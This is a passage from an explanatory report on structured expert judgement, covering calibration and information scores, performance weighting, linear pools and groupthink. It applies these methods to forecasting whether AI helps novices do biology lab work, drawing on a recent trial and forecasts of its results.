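Scores also depend on the number of questions. The shares (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) give a score of 0.002 with 10 questions but about 0.000001 with 20, because there is twice as much evidence of the same fault. To compare experts who answered different numbers of questions, the organisers use the smaller N in the formula for both.

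### The information score

An expert could get a decent calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The *information score* measures how far an expert's distribution is from one that spreads the probability evenly over all the values under consideration. For one question it is

Σ p × ln(p/r),

where r is the share of the whole span that each bin covers. For a percentage, the span can be 0 to 100. For other quantities, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles (and the true answer, if they know it) and add 10% at each end. They then average the scores over the questions.

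In the earlier example, one expert put the completion rate in a repeated trial at 3%, 10% and 30%, and a colleague put it at 5%, 25% and 60%. The first expert's bins cover 3%, 7%, 20% and 70% of the span, which gives an information score of 1.10. The colleague's score is 0.37. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range, but the link is loose. In Hanea and Nane's example, an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as one who answers 40, 50 and 60, even though the range is three times as wide, because the answers put nearly half the probability between 15 and 17.

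The model doesn't allow a 5th percentile of 0% for a completion rate, because that would mean a 5% chance of a negative rate. Analysts sometimes repair such an answer by adding a tiny amount, such as 0.00000001. But this puts 5% of the expert's probability in an extremely narrow bin, which the formula counts as very informative. If the first expert had answered 0% instead of 3%, the repair would raise the score from 1.10 to about 1.91. Asking the expert again is safer. For quantities that span more than about four powers of ten, such as the annual risk of an epidemic, Hanea and Nane advise measuring the span on a logarithmic scale.

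Narrow ranges are worth rewarding only in people who are also well calibrated. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues studied volunteers who forecast geopolitical events with the IDEA protocol. They found no reliable relationship between range width and forecast accuracy among the 53 volunteers who had answered at least 20 questions.

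### From scores to weights

Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get a weight of zero. For each of the other experts, the organisers multiply the calibration score by the information score, then divide the result by the sum of these products so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the first of the two panel members has an information score of 1 and the second a score of 2. Their products are 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 and 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036, so the first member gets 99.6% of the weight even without a cutoff. For equal weight, the second would have to be more than 450 times as informative as the first. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, so calibration almost entirely determines the weights. The model is designed this way because precise but wrong judgments mislead decision-makers.

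The formula works less well when both experts are good. If their information scores are equal and their calibration scores are 0.83 and 0.39, the first expert gets about twice the weight of the second. But Hanea and Nane say this difference in calibration scores should not count as evidence that either expert is better.

Organisers either use a conventional cutoff such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it low enough that every expert keeps some weight, or optimise it. To optimise it, they try each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, combine the remaining experts' judgments, and score the combination on the calibration questions as if it were a single expert. They then keep the cutoff that produces the best score. Cooke notes that optimising typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

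A computer could search for the weights that give the combined judgment the highest score, regardless of how well each expert scored. Cooke rejects this because the weights would look haphazard and because experts might distort their answers to influence the result. His formula with a cutoff is, in the long run, a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe.

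Another version of the model sets separate weights for each question, based on how informative each expert was on that question. The historian of weapons programmes could then give a wide range on a cell culture question and lose influence only there. This works only if experts can tell which questions they know less about.

An expert with zero weight can still contribute. Everyone's percentiles help set the span that the model uses for each question, and the organisers keep everyone's reasons. In a study of melting ice sheets, only two experts had any weight in the best combination, but removing a third, whose weight was zero, lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

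### The linear pool, and why averaging percentiles misleads

The organisers now have weights, but they still need to combine the answers. Cooke's model uses a *linear pool*, which is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions:

f(x) = Σ w × f_expert(x).

Three percentiles don't define a full distribution, so the organisers spread the probability evenly within each bin. They then add up the weighted distributions and read the combined percentiles off the total.

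Many people average the percentiles instead, as the organisers of the reef study did. This is easier to calculate but can produce a result that nobody on the panel would accept. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6. Each expert thinks there is less than a 5% chance that the truth lies in that range, but the averaged forecast assigns it 90%. The linear pool keeps half the probability near each expert's range, so its 90% range runs from about 0 to about 11, which reflects their disagreement.

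A less extreme example is the pair of experts whose averaged answer was 17.5%, with a range of 4% to 45%. An equal-weight linear pool of their answers happens to give about the same median, but its range is about 3% to 58%. The upper limit is 13 points higher because the pool allows for the possibility that the less optimistic expert is wrong.

The medians can differ too. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equal-weighted and performance-weighted linear pools were both quite close to 200.

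Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compare the two methods across 33 professional studies. When analysts averaged percentiles, the combined answer's calibration score fell below 0.05 in 18 of the studies. By Colson and Cooke's figures, the equal-weight linear pool scored that low in only one. Averaging percentiles doesn't always do so badly, and in the reef study the groups' averaged 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time. Other researchers, including Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), have argued for averaging percentiles. It probably does least harm when the experts' ranges overlap a good deal, which is more likely after a discussion.

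When probabilities are tiny, the highest estimate dominates a linear pool, as it does a simple average, and weights only partly reduce its influence. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.005% and has 90% of the weight, while another puts it at 1% and has the remaining 10%. The pooled risk is still about 0.10%, nearly all of it from the second expert.

### The record on questions with known answers

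In more than 50 of the 58 studies on Cooke's list, performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score (calibration times information) for the calibration questions. This is a weak test, because the organisers chose the weights to do well on those same questions. It would be better to test the weights on the target questions, but in most studies nobody ever learns the answers.

The usual substitute is *cross-validation*. The analysts set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and score the result on the rest. With ten questions there are 45 ways to choose eight, so they do this 45 times and average the scores. Cooke and colleagues cross-validated 49 studies done since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance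 weights scoring higher in at least 42 studies would be about one in five million.

On average, the combined score was 1.63 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights, but all of the gain came from higher information scores. The mean calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss small, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 and both figures are close to that. Performance weighting also gave ranges roughly half as wide. Which weighting is better depends on the decision, and a government that mainly fears being surprised by a rare event may prefer the wider ranges.

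The benefit also varied widely between panels. In Colson and Cooke's analysis, a 12-person panel on biological agents, which answered 12 calibration questions, did about twice as well with performance weights. An eight-person panel labelled "San Diego" did less than half as well with performance weights, although the weights had looked better on the full set of questions. The quality of the best expert explained more of this variation than anything else. In the 49 studies, performance weights multiplied the combined score by 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and by 1.2 where it was lower. The number of experts and questions mattered much less.

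Cooke and colleagues also tested single best estimates. The average of the experts' medians, their baseline, had a typical error 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted pool. They call this a 65% reduction in error, but it is about 39%. An equal-weight pool cut the error by about 32% from that baseline, so most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions rather than averaging medians. The small additional gain from weighting may be overstated, because Cooke and colleagues seem to have used the same questions to set the weights and measure the errors.

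Cooke and colleagues also tested the assumption behind all performance weighting, that some experts really are better than others. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, scored the resulting imaginary experts, and did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. Shuffling breaks up any consistent skill, so the shuffled panels show how much experts' scores would differ by chance alone.

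In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce this result in two or three studies. On this evidence, the differences between experts are real in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that they may be pure noise in about one panel in five.

The shuffled panels matched the performance of the worst real experts less often than that of the best. This is stronger evidence that some people are reliably bad at judging their own uncertainty than that some are reliably excellent. The test can't establish whether skill on calibration questions carries over to the target questions, because it used only answers to calibration questions.

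### The case against performance weights

Robert Clemen was the first to ask, in 2008, whether performance weights help on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and scored the new combination on the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the exercise on more studies and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 but none in a later set of 40. The performance-weighted combinations also did worse on the removed questions than on the ones used to set the weights.

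Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke explain this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. They do equally well over all ten tosses, so each gets half the weight and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the expert who favours heads does better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the other's weight, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The reverse happens when a head is removed. The weighted forecast therefore does badly on every removed toss, because each removal shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about it.

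This is a fair point about the test. Holding out 20% of the questions must have some of the same bias, so the 42 wins out of 49 may understate the advantage. But the example also shows how easily one question can change the weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the analysts calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

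Colson and Cooke also say that Lin and Cheng never reported checking their program against the standard software, and that some of their figures differ widely from the published ones. This may well explain part of the conflict. But the cross-validation program that Colson and Cooke used also contained minor errors, which came to light only after its developers, Eggstaff and colleagues, had published results from it.

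The broadest criticism came in Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment: Do Good Things Come to Those Who Weight?* (2015). Rowe also co-wrote the reviews of Delphi experiments. According to Hanea and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe doubt that anyone can measure stable differences between experts well enough to base weights on them. They also criticise how Cooke's model uses its two measures, and they want experiments that test whether the weights improve answers to real target questions. In a follow-up, they instead recommend a facilitated discussion in which the experts decide whose views should count for more.

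The shuffling test answers the first of these doubts for most panels, at least for differences as large as those between the worst experts and the rest. The demand for real target questions is much harder to meet. Hanea and colleagues, who favour performance weights, say they share this concern but argue that cross-validation is better than no validation. They reject weighting by conversation because nobody can check or repeat it, and because it encourages the group to follow its most confident members.

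The critics could add that the published tests mostly score performance weights on calibration times information, which is the quantity the weights are designed to maximise. Specialists also disagree about what a good score should reward. One commentator in the 2015 exchange thought that information usually matters more than calibration, while Hanea and colleagues think the opposite. Most of the favourable validation also comes from people who developed or promote the model. How close the medians come to the truth is an independent kind of evidence, because the model does not reward it directly. Colson and Cooke report that a large cross-validation of older studies found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of predictions.

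More recent work by one of the model's supporters is less favourable to it. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts with known answers and found that results varied more between questions than between experts, so the choice of questions matters more than the choice of experts. They also found that calibration scores were only weakly related to the size of experts' percentage errors, and that a different scoring rule was competitive with Cooke's.

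Results are mixed when organisers add the weights to IDEA. Hanea and colleagues tried it in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant, though they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Weighting probably had less room to help there, because the group consisted of the previous year's best performers, who probably differed less than an ordinary panel would. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to the reef study and concluded that the weights can improve IDEA's results, but that nobody can promise this beforehand. They think the main merit of scoring is that it shows which combination represents the uncertainty best, even if that is the equal-weight one.

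Performance weights can also exclude the only people on a mixed panel with direct knowledge of a question. About 27% of experts in past studies scored above 0.05, so a panel of 12 might have three such people. If they were the epidemiologist, the terrorism researcher and the superforecaster, the weights would leave the question about laboratory success to three people who may never have cultured cells. They may recognize how little they know and give suitably wide ranges, but the result would still omit what the specialists know.

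### When equal weights are safer

Equal weights are the better choice if every expert scores very badly. If the best calibration score on the panel is 0.00001 and the next best is 0.00000001, the formula gives almost all the weight to the first expert, whose probabilities are still very poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane write that the evidence gathered since 1991 seems to favour equal weights in such cases. The organisers should still check the equally weighted result. A five-person panel that Cooke lists as "Spain" scored about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights, so neither combination deserved much trust.

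Equal weights are also safer if the experts' scores are all respectable and close together, since performance weights would then mostly reflect luck. The same applies if the performance weights change completely when the organisers leave out a question or two, or if they do better than equal weights on the full set of questions but worse in cross-validation. Colson and Cooke themselves suggest that this last result could justify equal weights. Performance weights also have no sound basis without enough good calibration questions close to the subject of the target questions.

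For the panel of 12, the organisers could make the equal-weight linear pool the default and commit in writing, before anyone answers, to switch to performance weights only if these also outperform equal weights in cross-validation and more than one or two people keep a substantial share of the weight. A compromise would be to drop members with extremely low scores and weight the others equally. The shuffling results make this attractive because their clearest evidence is about which experts perform poorly, but Cooke and colleagues did not test it.

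## Calibration questions about AI and biology, and a first test

Cooke's weights depend entirely on the calibration questions. The method assumes that people who judge their own uncertainty well on those questions will also do so on the target questions, which is easier to believe when the two sets are similar. Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019) could easily match the two sets in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*. They wanted forecasts of how often bacteria in four European countries would resist antibiotics up to 2026, and they drew their ten calibration questions from the surveillance networks that publish those rates. AI and biology have no comparable data series, only one large laboratory trial, a few small ones and some test scores that go out of date quickly, so the organisers have to search more widely and accept worse questions.

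### Four kinds of question

Hanea and Nane classify calibration questions by when the answer becomes known and by how close the subject is to the target. In a *prediction*, nobody knows the answer yet, but it will come out soon after the elicitation. In a *retrodiction*, the organisers already know the answer and the experts ideally don't. The examples in this section are for a panel on AI and biological weapons.

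| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same field | Most desirable: the result of the next laboratory trial | Reasonably desirable: an unpublished figure from the last one |
| Adjacent field | Reasonably desirable: next year's count of laboratory accidents | Last resort: the failure rate in a past university course |

"Same field" is a strict standard. If the target is the number of salmonella infections in all of the Netherlands, Hanea and Nane would count a question about single Dutch provinces as adjacent rather than in the same field. By that standard, a question about students who have a teacher in the room is clearly adjacent to one about novices who work alone.

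Predictions are better because nobody can remember or look up the answer, but the organisers can't calculate any weights until the outcomes are known. Every calibration question should make experts weigh several uncertainties together, as the target questions do, rather than test their memory, and should ask for the answer in the same format as the target questions.

### Eight specimens

All of these questions are harmless, and all of them have something wrong with them.

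1. *What percentage of the AI group will complete the core tasks in Active Site's second trial?* (Same field, prediction.) Nothing could be closer to the target, but the result may come too late. Luck also matters a great deal. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants can swing the result, and in a group of 77 each person is worth 1.3 percentage points. The question may not separate experts much either. Among forecasters who knew the first trial's results, the middle half expected between 6% and 7.5% of AI users to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

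2. *What percentage of the AI group's prompts in the 2025 trial did participants send in the first two weeks?* (Same field, retrodiction.) If Active Site hasn't published the figure, few people can know it. But it has little to do with success in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

3. *What will be the highest published score on the Virology Capabilities Test by the end of March 2027?* (Same field, prediction.) This favours people who follow AI closely, and nearly everyone may get it wrong in the same direction. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected AI to match the best virologists on this test years later than it did.

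4. *In one university's introductory course last year, what percentage of students' cell cultures became contaminated?* (Adjacent, retrodiction.) The answer depends on the teacher and the equipment, and the panel's laboratory instructor has a large advantage.

5. *How many accidents will a national laboratory regulator list in its next annual report?* (Adjacent, prediction.) The count depends on how diligently laboratories report accidents as well as on how many they have. A new reporting rule could double it.

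6. *What share of companies that sell synthetic DNA will voluntarily screen their customers and orders at the end of 2027?* (Adjacent, prediction.) Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, suggests this as a useful short-run question. The organisers would first have to agree on a list of companies and find a way to check what each one does.

7. *How many biological attacks will the Global Terrorism Database list for 2026?* (Same field, prediction.) The database has averaged about 0.7 a year. If attacks occur independently at that rate, the answer will be zero or one in about 84% of years. Cooke's method needs three different percentiles, and nobody can give three sensible ones for a number that is nearly always zero or one.

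8. *How many malaria deaths will the World Health Organization estimate for 2026?* (Adjacent, prediction.) An epidemiologist can do well by extending last year's trend, which requires little judgment about uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the questions resolved so far from a 2022 tournament on global risks, and individual forecasters there failed to beat a formula that did just that.

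A panel could still use most of these questions, perhaps replacing the terrorism question with one about a more common kind of attack. The flaws do less harm when they differ from question to question, because then no single habit or job gives an expert an advantage on the whole set.

### How many to ask

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, regardless of the number of target questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the panel has no more than 35 target questions and at least a full day. Both figures come from practical experience, since nobody has properly studied how quickly experts tire.

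More questions make it harder to pass by luck. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer only 60% of the time. With ten questions, this expert still has a 17% chance of capturing at least eight answers, which looks respectable. The chance of capturing at least 80% of the answers falls to 9% with 15 questions and 5% with 20.

That arithmetic and the calibration score both assume that the questions are independent. If organisers short of material take ten questions from one trial, such as the success rate of each group at each of the five tasks, the questions will not be independent. An expert who expects beginners to do badly in a laboratory will guess low on all ten, and will score well or badly depending on how that one trial went. Ten such questions may provide little more information than two or three unrelated ones.

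Trial results are also noisy. Colson and colleagues told their experts about irregularities in the surveillance data, such as laboratories that report in some years but not others, and asked them to allow for these in their ranges. A panel should likewise tell members how many people are in each group of a trial and ask them to predict the reported percentage, so that their ranges allow for chance.

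### Leaked answers and home advantages

Anyone qualified to sit on the panel has probably read Active Site's results, which now make good practice questions and bad calibration questions. Knowing even a few answers can rescue a poor score. In the earlier example, a member whose ranges missed six answers out of ten, three on each side, scored 0.002. If that member had happened to know two of the missed answers, one on each side, the score could have been 0.10, which is above the usual cutoff. (Knowing everything is oddly less useful. An expert who gave all ten true answers as medians would score about 0.001, because the counting rule would put every answer in the same bin.)

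The organisers can ask members after each question whether they had seen the answer, and drop the question for everyone if anybody had. When the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator with the expert, in person or on a video call. They also warn against including the answers in the background reading. In an IDEA exercise, one member who knows an answer can give it to the group during the discussion, so it's safer to score the private first-round estimates.

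Questions that favour one discipline are harder to fix. Fifteen questions spread over the panel's six fields give each field only two or three, too few to score experts on their own subject. An expert who does well on the whole set may be good at judging uncertainty or may just know more of the fields.

The World Health Organization faced the same difficulty when it asked 72 experts how people catch diseases from food. In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report that each panel answered 10 to 15 calibration questions on subjects as varied as vegetable imports, child mortality and lead in children's blood. Only four of the 72 scored above 0.05, whereas more than a quarter of experts did in earlier studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of the distinct panels, compared with 97% of earlier studies. Aspinall and colleagues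 blame compromises forced by the project's size, such as remote interviews with people new to the method. Some questions were also far from the experts' daily work, which may have contributed. An equal-weight average of each panel's distributions was still acceptably accurate.

### Forecasting the Active Site trial

In August 2025, while its trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute for forecasts of the results. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what percentage of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI. This survey is the closest anyone has come to testing calibration questions on AI and biological weapons, although the institute did not use the answers to weight the respondents.

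| Median forecast, or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the survey can't show that.

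The overall median forecast of a 12% success rate for novices without AI was not clearly wrong. If each novice had a 12% chance of success, a trial of 76 people would still produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecasts for the AI group were clearly wrong, because even at the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

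Which group forecast best also depends on what the panel wants to know. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of a third. In the trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the control group. On this rough comparison of medians, the virologists were furthest off about novices' success rate but closest about the relative uplift from AI.

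Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are noisy because the groups are small, and that one such result can't establish that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject. None of the group differences they tested reached the usual threshold for significance. The closest was between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's (medians of 40% and 20%, p = 0.065). They also redrew each group many times at random from its own members, to see whether the ranking would hold in a slightly different sample. The ranking stayed the same in more than 75% of the redraws.

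To find the best individual forecasters, Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards percentiles for being both accurate and narrow. The top fifth were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. A random draw of 15 from the 77 participants would miss all the virologists only about 1.5% of the time, so this probably isn't pure luck. But if most of the 12 questions came from the trial, as seems likely, they amount to far fewer than 12 separate tests. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the 20% cutoff is arbitrary, although they tried others.

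### What weighting would have changed

The most accurate forecasters' estimates of the danger were not very different from everyone else's. Before the trial's results came out, the top 15's median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak of human origin in 2028 was 0.18% (about one in 560), compared with 0.3% (about one in 330) for the whole sample. A panel that relied only on the top 15 would have given its government much the same message.

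The top 15 also disagreed widely with each other. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range, compared with a 200-fold range for the whole sample.

Even the small difference between the medians may reflect a habit of giving low numbers rather than insight. Beginners did badly in the trial, so people with that habit scored well, and they would also give low numbers for an outbreak. If the trial had found a large effect, the same habit would have lowered their scores.

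The comparison of medians leaves out one way weights could matter, because a single very high estimate can dominate a linear pool. If one of the 77 forecasters had said 20%, that person would have added 0.26 percentage points to a simple average, nearly as much as the median itself. Removing that person for a poor score would have changed the average a great deal. The published medians and quartiles don't show whether anyone gave such a high estimate.

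When 65 of the forecasters answered again three months later, knowing the results, the top 15 changed their estimates much as the others did. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, while the overall median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Six of the 15 lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised theirs. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions by then, so neither the change nor the narrower range of answers that came with it can be attributed to the trial alone.

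The forecasters' conditional answers suggest that they had no settled view of how the trial relates to an outbreak. Before the results, their median forecasts were that 27% of the AI group would succeed and that the outbreak risk was 0.3%. But when asked to imagine a 2026 repeat in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%. The imagined trial had a weaker internet group, so AI contributed more in it, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Learning the results also lowered their estimates of the chance that novices could complete a full virus-making procedure by much more than it lowered their estimates of outbreak risk.

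### From novices in a laboratory to rare attacks

It was reasonable for the forecasters to treat the two so differently, because the number of beginners who fail at laboratory work is not evidence of how many people want to kill thousands of strangers. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that worked on the trial with Active Site, says the trial directly addressed only one threat, that of a novice using AI to do laboratory tasks they couldn't otherwise do. A forecaster's good record on questions about the trial should therefore count for more on some target questions than on others.

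The evidence that forecasting skill transfers between questions is strongest when the questions are of the same kind. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of results from 100 social science projects, 66 of which had reported results. People who forecast one study well tended to do well on others, which suggests that performance on past trials is a fair guide to whom to trust about the next one. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, as they did with Active Site, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

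DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate. But Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) found in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* that scientists forecast better in the areas they had studied. A panel should consider both findings before it dismisses its virologists.

Skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another at all. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts first gave percentiles for single quantities and then judged how strongly those quantities depended on each other. If anything, the experts who did better at one task did worse at the other. A panel that splits an attack into stages needs both skills.

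The 2022 tournament covers a wider gap, between events a few years away and catastrophes later in the century. It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute has now scored 38 of its 172 questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall but differed on particular subjects. For four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters came closer on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

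In both cases the superforecasters had expected less change. This made them less accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and more accurate on carbon capture, where it was slow. It also helped them on the Active Site trial. Organisers who choose mostly questions about AI test scores will therefore tend to give more weight to people who expect rapid change, while questions about laboratories and institutions will tend to favour people who expect little. The panel needs a mixture of questions, and the organisers should choose it before they know how anyone will score.

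The tournament also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so weighting people by their short-run accuracy would barely have moved the group's estimate, as in the Active Site study. Short-run skill could still help in judging catastrophes, since nobody knows yet who is right about those. Williams reports that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01% and biological risk experts at 1%, although only seven of those experts answered the final survey. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion in the tournament, neither side had materially changed the other's mind.

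A panel could therefore limit performance weights to the target questions that resemble its calibration questions. If members have answered a dozen reasonable questions about experiments with novices and AI models, their scores can help weight their answers about a repeated trial. The panel should keep equal weights for questions about how many people would attempt an attack, or how likely a release is to become an epidemic, unless it has calibration questions that test those judgments.

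## Groupthink and errors that experts share

Weights only shift influence between experts, so they can't help if the whole panel is wrong in the same direction. People usually blame such failures on groupthink, a word that covers at least four problems. Members may hide their doubts to fit in, defer to whoever is most senior, stay too close to the first number they hear, or spend the discussion on what everyone already knows. Organisers can address all four. But experts who have read the same few studies also tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never meet, and that is harder to fix.

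### Pressure to conform

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He thought the danger was greatest in close-knit groups that work under stress, hear little from outside experts and have a leader who pushes a preferred option. Members of such groups want agreement so much that they keep their doubts to themselves and stop looking for alternatives.

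Groupthink theory became famous with very little testing. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. In laboratory experiments, whether group members liked each other made little difference, and few experiments showed that groupthink conditions led to worse decisions. No study had confirmed the full chain of causes that Janis described. Some researchers wanted to drop the theory and others to repair it. A panel therefore has no good reason to avoid members who get on well.

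Much better evidence supports the narrower claim that people go along with a majority they can see is wrong. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. His participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people judging alone hardly ever made a mistake. When participants could write their answers privately, they conformed about two-thirds less often. This supports keeping the second estimate private, as Delphi and IDEA do, at least where members know better than the majority. On an uncertain question, a member may sincerely come to believe the majority, and a private estimate would not prevent that.

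Anonymity makes panel members somewhat less accountable. Nobody can ask an unnamed member to defend an estimate, and a member with a stake in the answer can shift the average without being noticed. Hanea and colleagues point out that members may also avoid defending an estimate because that would reveal whose it is, so the group never hears their reasons. A reasonable compromise is to publish answers and reasons under code names and let an independent auditor see who gave which.

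### Deference to senior members

*Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) reviews evidence that people treat rank, seniority and experience as signs of reliability. In a study of three-man American bomber crews in the 1950s, Paul Torrance found that crews nearly always accepted the right answer to a problem when the pilot had it, but accepted it less often when the gunner did. In the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, an expert's standing was at best a weak guide to accuracy, so deferring to it could do harm.

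The usual remedy is for senior members to speak last and for someone who gives no estimates to chair the discussion. The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiments that Turner and Pratkanis reviewed, groups discussed less when their leader was directive, but they didn't make measurably worse decisions. Having senior members speak last therefore probably brings out more views, but it may not improve the estimates. Bang and Frith are more positive about unhurried discussion, in which a well-argued opinion tends to sway people more than a confident one. But while senior members wait to speak, the group may spend half an hour on a misunderstanding that a senior virologist could have cleared up in a minute.

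### The first number heard

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration of *anchoring* in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. A published risk estimate of 0.3% should be even harder to ignore than an obviously irrelevant number.

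A private first estimate prevents members from anchoring on each other in the first round. Hanea and colleagues also ask for the lower and upper limits before the best estimate, so that people don't anchor on their own best guess. Neither step removes the influence of numbers that members read before they joined the panel. A first estimate can also become an anchor, as may have happened in the reef study, where participants changed few of their answers. There is strong evidence that anchoring exists, but weaker evidence that these steps make final estimates more accurate. Withholding other people's numbers and background material also means that some first estimates will rest on ignorance, and the panel has to spend discussion time correcting them.

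### Discussing what everyone already knows

Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate, although each group as a whole still had all the facts. Members mostly talked about the facts they had in common. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found the same pattern across 65 studies.

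This may be the most damaging of the four problems for a panel of 12 from different fields, because the organisers chose its members for knowing different things. The laboratory instructor may know how often beginners ruin their first cultures, and the AI evaluator may know which errors the newest models still make, but they may not think to mention it. Before the discussion, the organisers can ask each member to write down three relevant facts that the others probably don't know, and can tell everyone what each member specialises in. Stasser and two colleagues found in 1995 that groups brought up more of their unshared facts when members knew who the expert on each topic was. This support is moderate because the groups were students solving a puzzle with a definite answer. The main drawback is time, since a panel of 12 would need 72 minutes to get through the list at two minutes per fact.

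### Why private answers can share an error

Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters before the Active Site results came out. The forecasters had not seen each other's answers, yet most overestimated how well the novices would do. Anonymity prevents experts from influencing each other, but it can't remove a mistake they already share. If 12 experts all rely on one unusually unlucky trial, all 12 will be too pessimistic even if they answer privately.

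Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent, and a simple formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose the errors of n experts all have the same variance σ², and those of any two experts have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the error in the panel's average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

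For m independent experts it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number* of independent judgments:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors of 12 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the panel's average is only as reliable as the average of about 1.8 independent experts (12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5)).

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 12 experts | Effective number, 24 experts |
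|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
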